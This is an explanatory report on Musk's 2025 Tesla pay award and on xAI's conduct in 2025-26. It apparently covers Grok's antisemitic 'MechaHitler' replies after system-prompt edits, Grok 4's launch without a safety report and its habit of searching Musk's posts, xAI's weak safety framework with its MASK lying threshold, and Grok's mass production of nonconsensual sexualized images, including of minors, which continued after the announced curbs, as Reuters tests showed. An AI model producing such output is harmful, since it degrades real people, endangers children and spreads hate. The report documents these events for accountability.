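| 2 | $2.5 trillion | 2 | $634 | $21 billion |
| 3 | $3.0 trillion | 3 | $760 | $45 billion |
| 4 | $3.5 trillion | 4 | $887 | $78 billion |
| 5 | $4.0 trillion | 5 | $1,014 | $120 billion |
| 6 | $4.5 trillion | 6 | $1,140 | $171 billion |
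| 7 | $5.0 trillion | 7 | $1,267 | $231 billion |
| 8 | $5.5 trillion | 8 | $1,394 | $299 billion |
| 9 | $6.0 trillion | 9 | $1,520 | $377 billion |
| 10 | $6.5 trillion | 10 | $1,647 | $464 billion |
| 11 | $7.5 trillion | 11 | $1,901 | $608 billion |
| 12 | $8.5 trillion | 12 | $2,154 | $771 billion |

The last two columns assume that Tesla has 3.946 billion shares and that the price holds until Musk's shares vest, or become fully his. That share count is the 3.756 billion shares Tesla had in April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026), minus the interim award and plus the shares Musk received in June. The gains are before tax.

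That total includes the 424 million shares of the 2025 award, because Tesla has already issued them in restricted form. The agreement defines market value as the share price multiplied by all outstanding shares, so the unearned shares appear to count toward the targets that Musk must reach to earn them. Without them, a market value of $2 trillion would require a share price of $568 instead of $507.

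Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, told Bloomberg in an interview filed by Tesla that the company had to almost double in size before Musk reached the lowest market value step. The share price would now have to rise only 52% from its level of $334.09 on the day of the grant, because Tesla has since issued so many shares to Musk.

Musk can meet the operating goals in any order, and no goal belongs to a particular part.

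| Goal | What counts |
|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles delivered | Every Tesla since the company's first car |
| 10 million driving subscriptions | Paid access to Tesla's driving software (FSD), averaged over three months |
| 1 million robots delivered | Optimus humanoids and other mobile machines that use AI, but not vehicles |
| 1 million robotaxis in operation | Vehicles carrying passengers with no human driver, averaged over three months |
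| $50 billion, $80 billion, $130 billion, $210 billion and $300 billion of adjusted profit (five goals) | Profit over any four consecutive quarters |
| $400 billion of adjusted profit, three times (three goals) | Three separate periods of four quarters |

Adjusted profit leaves out interest, taxes, depreciation and stock-based pay, so the cost of Musk's award does not reduce it. To earn the last two parts of the award, he must also draw up a succession plan that the directors approve.

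The goals vary in difficulty. Tesla reported that by June 2026 it had delivered 9.7 million vehicles, up from 8.0 million a year earlier, and had 1.48 million driving subscriptions, up from 0.95 million. At that pace, it would deliver its 20 millionth vehicle in about 2032. If subscriptions kept growing by 56% a year, they would pass 10 million in late 2030. Musk could therefore earn two parts of the award, worth about $21 billion at a market value of $2.5 trillion, before Tesla had sold many robots or run many robotaxis. The top profit goals are much harder to reach, since $400 billion is about 24 times what Tesla earned in 2024.

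The definitions also make the goals slightly easier for Musk to meet. Driving software counts even if a human has to supervise it, and a single car can count toward the vehicle, subscription and robotaxi goals. Nothing excludes robots that Tesla sells to SpaceX or subscriptions that SpaceX buys, although Tesla's disinterested directors (those with no personal interest in the award) decide whether Musk has met a goal.

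### One part worked through

Suppose that in early 2029 Tesla's average market value reaches $2 trillion and the company has met one operating goal. Musk would then earn one part of the award, 35.3 million shares worth $17.9 billion at $507 each.

Tesla deducts $334.09 from the value of each share, so Musk profits only from the rise in price since the grant. The deduction comes to $11.8 billion, which leaves him $6.1 billion, or about 12 million shares. He can instead pay the $11.8 billion in cash and keep all the shares in that part.

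Musk could vote all 35.3 million shares from 2029, but he would have to remain in a qualifying job at Tesla until March 2033 for them to vest. He also has to hold each part of the award for at least five years after earning it, so he could not sell these shares until 2034. If Tesla's price had fallen to $400 by the vesting date, they would be worth $2.3 billion to him. At any price below $334.09, they would be worth nothing. Parts that he earns after September 2030 vest in September 2035.

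If Tesla reached a market value of $2 trillion in 2029 without meeting any operating goal, Musk would earn nothing and gain no votes that year, but the market value step would permanently count as met. If Tesla's value then fell to $1 trillion and it delivered its 20 millionth vehicle in 2032, he would earn that part of the award even though the company was worth half the target. At about $253 a share, the part would bring him no money unless the price recovered before it vested, but he could vote the shares in the meantime. If Tesla instead met no operating goal by September 3, 2035, he would lose the part.

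Musk's incentive to push the share price past the level that earns him part of the award is fairly small compared with what he already owns. At $507 a share, a 1% rise in Tesla's price adds about $3.5 billion to the value of the roughly 700 million shares he held in June 2026. Earning the first part of the award is therefore worth about as much to him as a 1.7% rise. The six-month average also makes it hard to earn a part with a well-timed announcement.

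### When the goals fall away

Musk can earn shares without meeting the operating goals if an event outside Tesla's control seriously harms its chances of reaching the subscription, robot or robotaxi goal. Examples in the agreement include wars, pandemics, natural disasters, and laws and enforcement policies that restrict driving software, robots or robotaxis. This exception applies only after September 3, 2028, and Tesla's market value must have averaged the required amount over a full year.

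It is unclear how much such an event would excuse. The clause's heading refers only to the newer product goals, which suggests that Musk would still have to meet the profit goals. But its text allows one or more parts to be earned "despite not meeting the required number of Operational Milestones", which could include the profit goals. The disinterested directors would decide.

If another company took over Tesla, the operating goals would no longer apply. Musk would earn each part of the award whose market value target was met by the takeover price, and lose the rest. This provision became important when SpaceX and Tesla began to discuss a merger.

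The award's terms limit how far Musk can meet its targets through acquisitions. If Tesla buys a company for more than $20 billion, every remaining market value step rises by the purchase price, and the profit goals also rise if the acquired company earns more than $2 billion a year. Purchases of $20 billion or less don't change the market value steps, nor does buying a minority stake in a company such as xAI.

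### From $1 trillion to $158 billion

The headline figure of $1 trillion is 12% of $8.5 trillion. Tesla calls the award 12% of the company because 424 million shares are about 12% of its other shares. If the total includes the award's shares, the fraction is 10.7%, or $913 billion at the top step. The deduction of $334.09 per share, $142 billion in all, reduces that to $771 billion. Musk would receive this amount only if Tesla met every condition within ten years.

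Tesla reported Musk's total pay for 2025 as $158 billion, though he received none of it, according to Quartz (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained that Tesla had met none of the new targets. Chen (2026), in *Musk's Latest Compensation Highlights $132B Award and $26B Forfeiture*, attributes $132.3 billion of the total, an accounting value, to the 2025 performance award and $26.1 billion to the interim award, which Musk has since forfeited.

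The $132 billion is an estimate of what the award was worth when Tesla granted it. Accountants usually make such estimates by simulating thousands of possible paths for the share price and averaging the results. On most paths Tesla's market value never comes near $8.5 trillion, so the average is far below the maximum. A one-in-ten chance of receiving $771 billion, for example, would be worth about $77 billion. Musk's award is worth more than that partly because it also pays out at the lower steps. The estimate is generous because it assumes that Tesla will meet every operating goal.

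Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy, put the market value of the award's shares at $141.5 billion on the day of the grant. Tesla's preliminary accounting estimate at the time was $87.75 billion. The final estimate was probably higher because Tesla's share price rose by about a third between the grant in September and the shareholder vote in November.

### The case for the award and the case against

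A special committee of two directors, Denholm and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, negotiated the award. The board's main argument was that Tesla needed to keep Musk. In October 2025 Tesla told shareholders that companies were competing to bring AI products to market and that the board had considered what Tesla would look like without him. Tesla also acknowledged that he had "other pursuits". The board had also warned that he might quit if shareholders rejected the award, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s $1 trillion Tesla pay plan wins shareholder approval* (2025). In a video that Tesla released, Denholm described him as "motivated by audacious goals".

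Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services, the two firms that large investors rely on most for voting advice, opposed the award. Glass Lewis (2025) called it "excessively dilutive", meaning the new shares would shrink everyone else's fraction of the company too much. An investor with 1% of Tesla's other shares would own about 0.89% of the company if Musk earned the whole award and paid the deduction in cash. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Tesla's largest outside shareholders, also voted against the award, citing its size, the dilution and Tesla's dependence on one person.

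Other opponents thought Musk had not earned such a reward. Tesla's share price had fallen from about $480 in December 2024 to $222 in April 2025, while he was working for the Trump administration, though it had partly recovered by September. Laura Montoya, New Mexico's state treasurer, said he had badly damaged the company. In an interview that Tesla filed with regulators, Denholm replied that the plan was about future performance and that Musk would get nothing if he missed the goals.

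Dilution alone is a weak objection to the award. If Tesla reached $8.5 trillion, the investor's 0.89% would be worth about $76 billion, against less than $12 billion for the original 1% on the day of the grant. It is less clear whether Musk needed the award as an incentive. He already owned 413 million shares, which would gain about $750 billion if Tesla reached the top step. But he would make that money even if someone else ran the company, whereas the award pays him only if he stays. Its value to other shareholders therefore depends on how likely he was to leave and how much Tesla would have lost. The board thought both were high, but it could not test either, and Musk had an interest in keeping his threat to leave credible.

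Shareholders approved the award by 1.892 billion votes to 565 million, or 77% of the votes cast for or against. Musk could vote his own shares, but even if he cast all of them in favor, more than 70% of the remaining votes supported the award. At the same meeting, shareholders rejected a proposal to repeal Tesla's 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits, so few investors could challenge the award in court.

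### The vote on investing in xAI

A shareholder proposed that Tesla's board authorize an investment in xAI. The vote was advisory, so the board could ignore it. Glass Lewis recommended voting against the proposal, arguing that shareholders should not decide such matters, and listed the board's position as undetermined.

| | Shares | Portion of the total |
|---|---|---|
| For | 1,058,999,435 | 43.3% |
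| Against | 916,321,296 | 37.4% |
| Abstaining | 473,073,200 | 19.3% |

The xAI proposal won 53.6% of the votes cast for or against it. But Tesla's bylaws generally treat an abstention as a vote against, so a proposal needs more than half of all votes, including abstentions. This one fell about 165 million votes short. A proposal to elect every director annually passed that day with 54.3% of the votes for or against, because hardly anyone abstained.

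Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) pointed out that the xAI proposal drew more than twice as many abstentions as any other. Many large investors follow the board's advice, but the board gave none on this proposal. The next-highest number of abstentions, 182 million, came on a proposal to end supermajority voting rules, where Glass Lewis also listed the board's position as undetermined. No other proposal drew more than 43 million. Musk's 413 million shares would account for most of the abstentions on xAI if he abstained because the vote concerned his own company, but Tesla publishes only the totals.

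Investors also had good reason to hesitate, since Musk owned a larger share of xAI than of Tesla and would gain if Tesla paid too much. But Tesla's shareholders had missed out on xAI's growth since 2023. The vote could not settle a fair price, and it gave the directors no clear instruction on whether to invest. They promised to examine the next steps "in light of these voting results", and Tesla bought xAI shares early the next year.

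### Musk's work for xAI, and safety

To earn and keep shares, Musk must be Tesla's chief executive or, if the disinterested directors approve, the executive in charge of its products or operations. The agreement does not set minimum hours, restrict his work for other companies or require him to offer AI projects to Tesla before xAI. The board left these terms out knowing that he had other jobs. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A* lists his positions at SpaceX, xAI and Neuralink, a maker of brain implants.

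Tesla's directors kept some power over Musk, who would lose any unvested shares if they dismissed him for gross neglect that harmed Tesla or for persistently defying their reasonable instructions. They could in principle instruct him to spend more time at Tesla. The award also gives him a financial reason to do so, though share awards from xAI and SpaceX give him a reason to spend time at those companies instead.

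The award sets no safety conditions for Tesla's or xAI's products, and none of its twelve goals depends on crash rates, injuries or safety test results. Tesla can reclaim shares if it has to correct its financial statements, but the agreement has no equivalent rule for a dangerous product. Musk would still bear some of the cost indirectly, because a fine or damages payment would reduce adjusted profit and a serious accident might keep Tesla's market value below the next step.

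The exception for government restrictions weakens even that incentive. If regulators barred Tesla's robotaxis as unsafe, Musk might still earn parts of the award without meeting the robotaxi goal, as long as Tesla's market value stayed high enough. The directors could refuse to apply the exception by arguing that Tesla had caused the problem, since the event must be outside the company's control.

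xAI's safety decisions can affect the award only through Tesla. A harmful version of Grok might put off Tesla's customers or investors, and a 1% fall in Tesla's share price would cost Musk close to $3 billion on the shares he held in June 2026. That is a substantial reason to avoid a scandal at xAI. It does nothing to discourage a risky release that Tesla's investors would not notice or would welcome.

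### Musk's votes in Tesla

Musk (2026) reported in *Schedule 13G*, a disclosure required of large shareholders, that he held 699.6 million Tesla shares in June 2026, or 19.9% of the votes. His trust held 413 million of them, and he got the other 286 million by exercising options from the 2018 award. He had options on 304 million shares, but Tesla apparently kept the rest to cover the exercise price, which implies a share price of about $405. He held about 13% of the votes before the exercise, and none of the increase came from the 2025 award, from which he had earned no shares.

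The 19.9% excludes the 424 million shares of the 2025 award. Tesla's corporate secretary votes the unearned shares in the same proportions as everyone else's, so they cannot change the result of an ordinary ballot. They make a slight difference when a proposal needs a fixed fraction of all outstanding shares, because many shareholders never vote, while the secretary always votes these shares. For example, if 80% of the other shares are voted and three quarters of those are in favor, the proposal has the support of 60% of the other shares, but 61.6% of all outstanding shares once the unearned ones are included.

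Musk has just under a fifth of Tesla's votes, so he does not have voting control as he did at xAI, but he needs far fewer allies to win a vote than any other shareholder would. Each part of the award he earns adds a little less than one percentage point. If he sells nothing and Tesla issues no other shares, the seventh part, at a market value of $5 trillion, would take him past the 25% he asked for in 2024, and the whole award would take him to about 28%.

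## July 2025 to January 2026: safety decisions at xAI under private ownership

Musk could outvote all other shareholders combined at xAI, which he could not do at Tesla. As a private company, xAI also did not have to disclose its risks or finances to the public. Between July 2025 and January 2026, it rewrote Grok's instructions, released a new model, adopted a safety framework and gave everyone on X an image editor. In its public explanations, xAI did not name who approved these decisions.

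### Grok's instructions and the posts of July 8

Before Grok processes a user's message, it receives standing instructions called a system prompt. Engineers can change the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, so a careless change can reach the public quickly. This had already happened twice in 2025. In February the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI executive blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized edit, started publishing its prompts and promised to prevent employees from changing them without review.

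Musk complained in June that Grok was repeating the views of established media, and on July 4 he announced that it had improved significantly. Within days, xAI was instructing Grok in its published prompt to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In public replies on X on July 8, Grok praised Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

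Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please. On July 12 xAI apologized and blamed an update to the software that ran Grok's account on X, not the underlying model. The update, which was live for about 16 hours, had brought back old instructions telling Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. The second instruction would lead Grok to answer extremist posts with extreme replies.

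This explanation fits the posts, many of which were replies to users who were provoking Grok. But xAI did not say who had written or approved the update, or whether anyone had carried out the review the company promised in May. Musk had publicly asked for a less politically correct Grok, so the general direction came from him, but no published evidence shows that he saw the update's wording.

The incident did xAI little visible harm. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, and a Polish minister promised to complain to the European Commission. Six days after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

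### Grok 4 arrives without a safety report

Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream on the night of July 9, about a day after the antisemitic posts. xAI did not publish a model card, also called a system card, with Grok 4. Developers usually publish one with an important new model to describe how they tested it for dangers and what they found.

Researchers at other AI laboratories publicly objected. In Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek customarily publish such documents. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's failure to do so "reckless", according to Fortune (2025). Publication was not consistent across the industry. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that spring without a system card, and Google had published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Although both critics worked for xAI's competitors, anyone could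 check their complaint by looking for the document.

xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, according to Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety and directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. xAI did not release the results at the time. It published a model card on August 20, six weeks after the launch, when Grok 4 had already been answering questions from the public on X.

Users meanwhile found a problem that ordinary testing might have caught. When asked about divisive subjects such as the war in Gaza, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said it had not instructed the model to do this. The model had apparently reasoned that, as an xAI product, it should find out what xAI or Musk thought. The company changed the prompt within a week of the launch.

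### The safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised governments they would publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. In February 2025, xAI published a draft that applied only to "future models not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). The company promised to update it within three months but took six. The new version, issued on August 20, applied to current models (xAI, 2025). On December 30, two days before a California law on frontier AI took effect, xAI replaced it with a third version, which the company says complies with that law (xAI, 2025).

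All three versions cover two kinds of risk. The first is malicious use, mainly help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it.

| | February draft | August | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology and chemistry | Example limits on test scores, such as 15% on a virology test | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Same as August |
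| Hacking ability | Example limit of 30% on one test and 50% on another | No limit | No limit |
| Lying under pressure | Example limit of 50% | Less than 50% | Less than 50% |
| Desire for power, resistance to correction | Example limits | No limit | No limit |
| If a running system makes a catastrophe much more likely | xAI "would" shut it down temporarily | xAI "may" do so | xAI "may" do so |
| Responsible people | An unnamed "risk owner" each for weapons, cyber and loss of control | Unnamed risk owners, areas not specified | Unnamed risk owners, who also audit compliance |

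The August version changed what the biology limit measures as well as its size. The draft would have limited Grok's knowledge, as measured by the virology test, and its example limit of 15% was well below the 35.4% that the best models had already scored. The August version limits how often Grok answers dangerous questions. This rule is more realistic for a public chatbot because a filter can block answers the model could otherwise give, but it offers no protection if somebody gets around the filter.

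The limit on lying is harder to defend. xAI measures lying with a test called MASK, which compares a model's answers to the same question asked neutrally and under pressure to lie. A model that lies 49% of the time passes. Grok 4 scored 43%, and Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, scored 49% in one of its two modes. MASK is the only test to which xAI attached a limit for loss of control, but AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that it has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control, since a model can be honest under this kind of pressure and still be dangerous.

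The limits also bind xAI only loosely. Under the draft, safeguards were adequate only if a model's scores were within the limits, but xAI dropped that condition from later versions. Every version allows xAI to release a model that fails a test if the expected benefits outweigh the risks, and no version specifies who makes that judgment. Anthropic's policy at the time gave release decisions to its chief executive and a designated safety officer, so outsiders knew who was responsible. Musk may well have had the final word at xAI, though the framework does not mention him.

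The August and December versions also describe Grok's public presence on X as a safety measure. xAI says it monitors how people use Grok there and responds quickly to problems, and that this speeds up its work on risk. Public scrutiny exposed the July posts within hours, but it can catch faults only after release, and the people who find them may be the ones harmed.

Outside assessors rated xAI poorly and no company highly. xAI received a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), whose reviewers finished scoring just before Grok 4 came out. In December it received another D in the institute's next *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the highest grade among eight companies was Anthropic's C+. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as nuclear power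 and aviation, and gave none more than 35% of the available points.

xAI's safety framework was voluntary until the end of 2025. California law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. xAI's framework would be difficult to violate because it contains few firm commitments.

### Devin Kim's dismissal

The August framework promised that employees could report breaches of it anonymously and without retaliation. A few weeks later xAI dismissed Devin Kim, an engineer who had joined in 2024 and risen to a leadership position within months. Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut.

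Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety, especially with Grok, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. His complaint blames Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor. It alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba disregarded his instructions and abruptly fired Kim just before Kim was to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. Neither company immediately commented.

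If Kim is right, the failure lay with people below Musk, who either did not know that his instructions were being ignored or did not enforce them. But Kim also has a legal reason to tell the story this way. An engineer fired for insisting on the owner's policy has a more sympathetic case than one who wanted a stricter policy. California law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but usually not those who only disagree with a company about how careful it should be. The complaint argues that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

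The Center for AI Safety named Kim its president the week before he sued. The center's director had advised xAI, so the appointment suggests that someone who knew the company took Kim seriously. It is not evidence of Ba's reasons for dismissing him, which no court has examined yet.

### More users, and more sexual content

The framework sets no limit for sexual images, and xAI was loosening its rules on them while it wrote the August version. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the most detailed account. It draws on internal documents and on interviews, some anonymous, with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, among others. Musk and the companies did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions.

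After Musk left his government job in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. Two people told The Post that in meeting after meeting he promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. Around the same time, xAI asked the staff who trained Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with disturbing and sexual material. The company had previously told several teams to skip such material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but two people said the rule had changed by that summer.

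In July xAI released Ani, an animated companion in a short black dress. Ani's instructions, which The Post obtained and verified, were to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Other companions were instructed to throw in a fun question if a conversation stalled. Barak had warned that companion mode tried to amplify the worst existing problems of emotional dependence on chatbots. Some engineers left xAI after managers assigned them to Ani instead of technical projects, according to a September 2026 report in Herald Business.

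The change also affected Tesla's customers. Grok became available in Tesla cars in July 2025. A former manager told The Post that xAI staff training Grok heard lewd conversations between it and people in the cars.

Growth was therefore an explicit goal inside xAI, and the companions' instructions show that the company used sexual and emotional content to pursue it. The evidence that xAI relaxed its rules on images for the same reason is weaker, because it is mainly inference by former employees. The Post does not report anyone at xAI citing fundraising as a reason. xAI closed a $20 billion funding round on January 6, 2026, during the scandal over Grok's images, but investors in a round of that size usually commit well before it closes.

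### December 2025: an image editor for everyone on X

In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting. The Consumer Federation of America complained to regulators at the time, when the tool was a separate app that made it somewhat difficult to use photos of real people (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). In December xAI built its editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could then reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly.

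Grok's written rules were permissive. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's complaint quotes prompts xAI had published. They told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Virginia argues that most large developers prevented their products from making sexual images. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told The Post that Grok was completely unlike any other service that alters images.

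X's existing defenses were also poorly suited to the new tool. Platforms usually find child sexual abuse material by comparing each upload with a database of known illegal images. This method misses images Grok has just made, because they are not in any database.

The most widely cited estimate of how many sexualized images Grok posted on X comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk's X unsuccessfully sued in 2023. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted there between December 29 and January 8, and used an AI tool to find the sexualized ones. These made up about 65% of the sample, which implies a total of about 3 million. Another 101 images in the sample, or about 0.5%, appeared to sexualize children, which implies about 23,000.

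Sampling error alone gives the figure for children a range of 19,000 to 28,000. The center's definitions affect the count more, because it included people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses. It also did not see users' requests, so it could not tell which images showed real people who had not consented. Some may have shown consenting adults or people who do not exist. The New York Times, using a narrower approach, counted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* gives an estimated peak of 6,700 images an hour, which is lower than the average of 11,400 an hour implied by the center's total. The estimates differ by a factor of about two.

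Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made with Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). He added that Grok refuses illegal requests and that xAI immediately fixes the problem when somebody tricks Grok. His denial conflicts with several later lawsuits, but it is compatible with the center's estimate, because a sexualized picture of a child in a bikini is not a naked image.

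Two people told The Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Others at X had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. In June 2025, a post about Grok undressing women received more than 27 million views. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok had complied with about 90% of requests to undress women since the spring.

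xAI had few people to act on these warnings. Its AI safety team, which worked on dangers such as cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025, The Post reported, against dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Herald Business put it at about six by the end of the year. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and Grok's behavior announced in early December that they were leaving. Intelligibberish names them as Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen and says that none gave a reason, so their departures are weak evidence of a dispute. The site also repeats a claim, which CNN had attributed to one anonymous source, that Musk had been "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator shortly before the scandal.

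### The restrictions of January 2026

The French government called some of Grok's sexual images "clearly illegal" on January 2, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Musk joked about the images at first. A week later, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users but left it free in the separate Grok app. Rankin describes this as a response to bans in Malaysia and Indonesia and to investigations elsewhere. Both countries announced their bans just after the change, but pressure from other governments had been building all week.

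Charging for the tool made users easier to identify because they had to give payment details. xAI also earned money from the people who kept using it, and Virginia says the change "simply made that generation profitable".

Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another on January 14. That day X said it would block images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The wording ties the restriction to local law rather than to harm, as Musk did when he described Grok's operating principle. This suggests that legal pressure mattered more than a change of mind about the images, though xAI has not published its reasoning.

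The Post found that, despite the restrictions, Americans could still make such images in the Grok app after the announcement. Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) summarizes the test. xAI also began recruiting for its safety team, including someone to build systems for detecting child abuse material.

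Grok gained users during the scandal. Its average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, and Musk celebrated on X as the app reached first place in several countries. The scandal presumably caused part of that rise, but a new feature and heavy publicity would also have attracted people who had no interest in using Grok to undress people in images.

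### Investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general ordered xAI on January 16 to stop creating and spreading child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images, citing state laws on both, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. A week later, 35 attorneys general from both parties asked the company how it would prevent new images, delete existing ones, punish users who made them, and let people on X stop Grok from editing their posts. They wanted xAI to remove Grok's ability to make such images, not just put it behind a paywall, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. The European Commission opened an investigation of X on January 26, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3, according to Branch's *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (2026).

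The first lawsuits came from people in the pictures. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued on January 15, alleging that Grok had altered photos of her, including some from her childhood, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She told The Post that Musk used to show her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unapologetic about one's opinions. This is a rare first-hand claim about his role, but she was in a custody dispute with him at the time. A woman and two girls filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in federal court in March. Baltimore sued under its consumer protection law later that month, according to Stempel's *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’* (2026).

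Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and xAI on November 23, 2026. Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". It also accuses X of making misleading statements in January about the new restrictions. The Post and Reuters tests support the accusation about misleading statements, but the allegation about safeguards concerns motive. Rankin points out that both states rely heavily on press investigations, so their complaints add less independent evidence than they appear to.

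New Mexico went further on December 1 by suing Musk himself along with his companies. Its 83-page complaint alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of adults and children in the state without their consent. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that these included "material depicting real children living in the State". According to Faisal's *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (2026), the state alleges that staff, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok tended to make such images, sometimes without being asked, and that management dismissed or ignored the warnings. The state also accuses the companies of using, without notice or consent, photos that people had posted on X to train Grok to make images that looked more like real people.

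The dates of those warnings will be important. A warning that reached Musk before December 2025 would suggest that he accepted the risk when xAI opened the tool to everyone on X, while one that reached him in January would show only that he reacted slowly. Bot Mutiny notes that the state's announcement gives no dates. The Post's sources described earlier warnings to managers at X but did not say whether Musk received them. Owners are not usually liable for what their companies do, so New Mexico will probably have to prove that Musk took part in the decisions or knowingly allowed them.

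The size of any penalty is just as uncertain. New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each willful violation and Virginia $2,500. New Mexico's fine would be $500,000, a trivial sum for SpaceX, if the court counted only a hundred images of state residents, but it could reach billions of dollars if the court counted every time a resident saw a misleading claim about Grok's safety. New Mexico has also asked the court to make the companies give up their profits from the alleged conduct. The state recently won a jury verdict against Meta under the same law.

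Musk and his companies had not publicly answered New Mexico's complaint by early December. In response to Virginia and Oregon, xAI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or made with AI, and said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In July 2026, it sued one such user, accusing them of using Grok to turn ordinary photos into child abuse material, according to Maruf's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. Many of the images from December and January required only that a user reply to a photo and ask, though some users did look for ways around Grok's limits.

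## July 2025 to February 2026: money and equipment for xAI, then its sale to SpaceX

While Grok was causing these scandals, xAI was spending far more than it earned. In 2025 the AI business, which includes X, took in $3.2 billion and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. About $4.6 billion of its costs were depreciation and share-based pay, which used no cash that year. But the loss doesn't include most of the $12.7 billion that xAI spent on data centers, chips and other equipment. Before interest, the business used roughly $14 billion of cash, or $1.2 billion a month.

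Spending then accelerated. The AI business used about $8.3 billion from January to March 2026, counted in the same way. At that rate, the $20 billion xAI raised from investors in January would have lasted about seven months.

xAI could raise such sums, but it had to pay heavily to borrow. In June 2025 it borrowed $5 billion, most of it at 12.5% interest, which lenders charge when they see a real risk of losing their money. During 2025 it also sold outside investors about $17.9 billion of preferred shares, whose owners get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. Musk's other companies provided money and equipment too, as did a firm run by one of his closest friends.

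### Payments between the companies

SpaceX disclosed most of these payments in its prospectus, in millions of dollars:

| From | To | For | 2024 | 2025 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Tesla | Goods and services, mostly batteries | 191 | 506 | 303 |
| SpaceX | Tesla | Goods and services, including Cybertrucks | 4 | 147 | 4 |
| Tesla | xAI | Services | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tesla | X | Advertising | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 |
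| xAI | Valor | Leases of computing equipment | 0 | 885 | 1,917 |
| xAI | Musk Industries, owned by Musk | Rent | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
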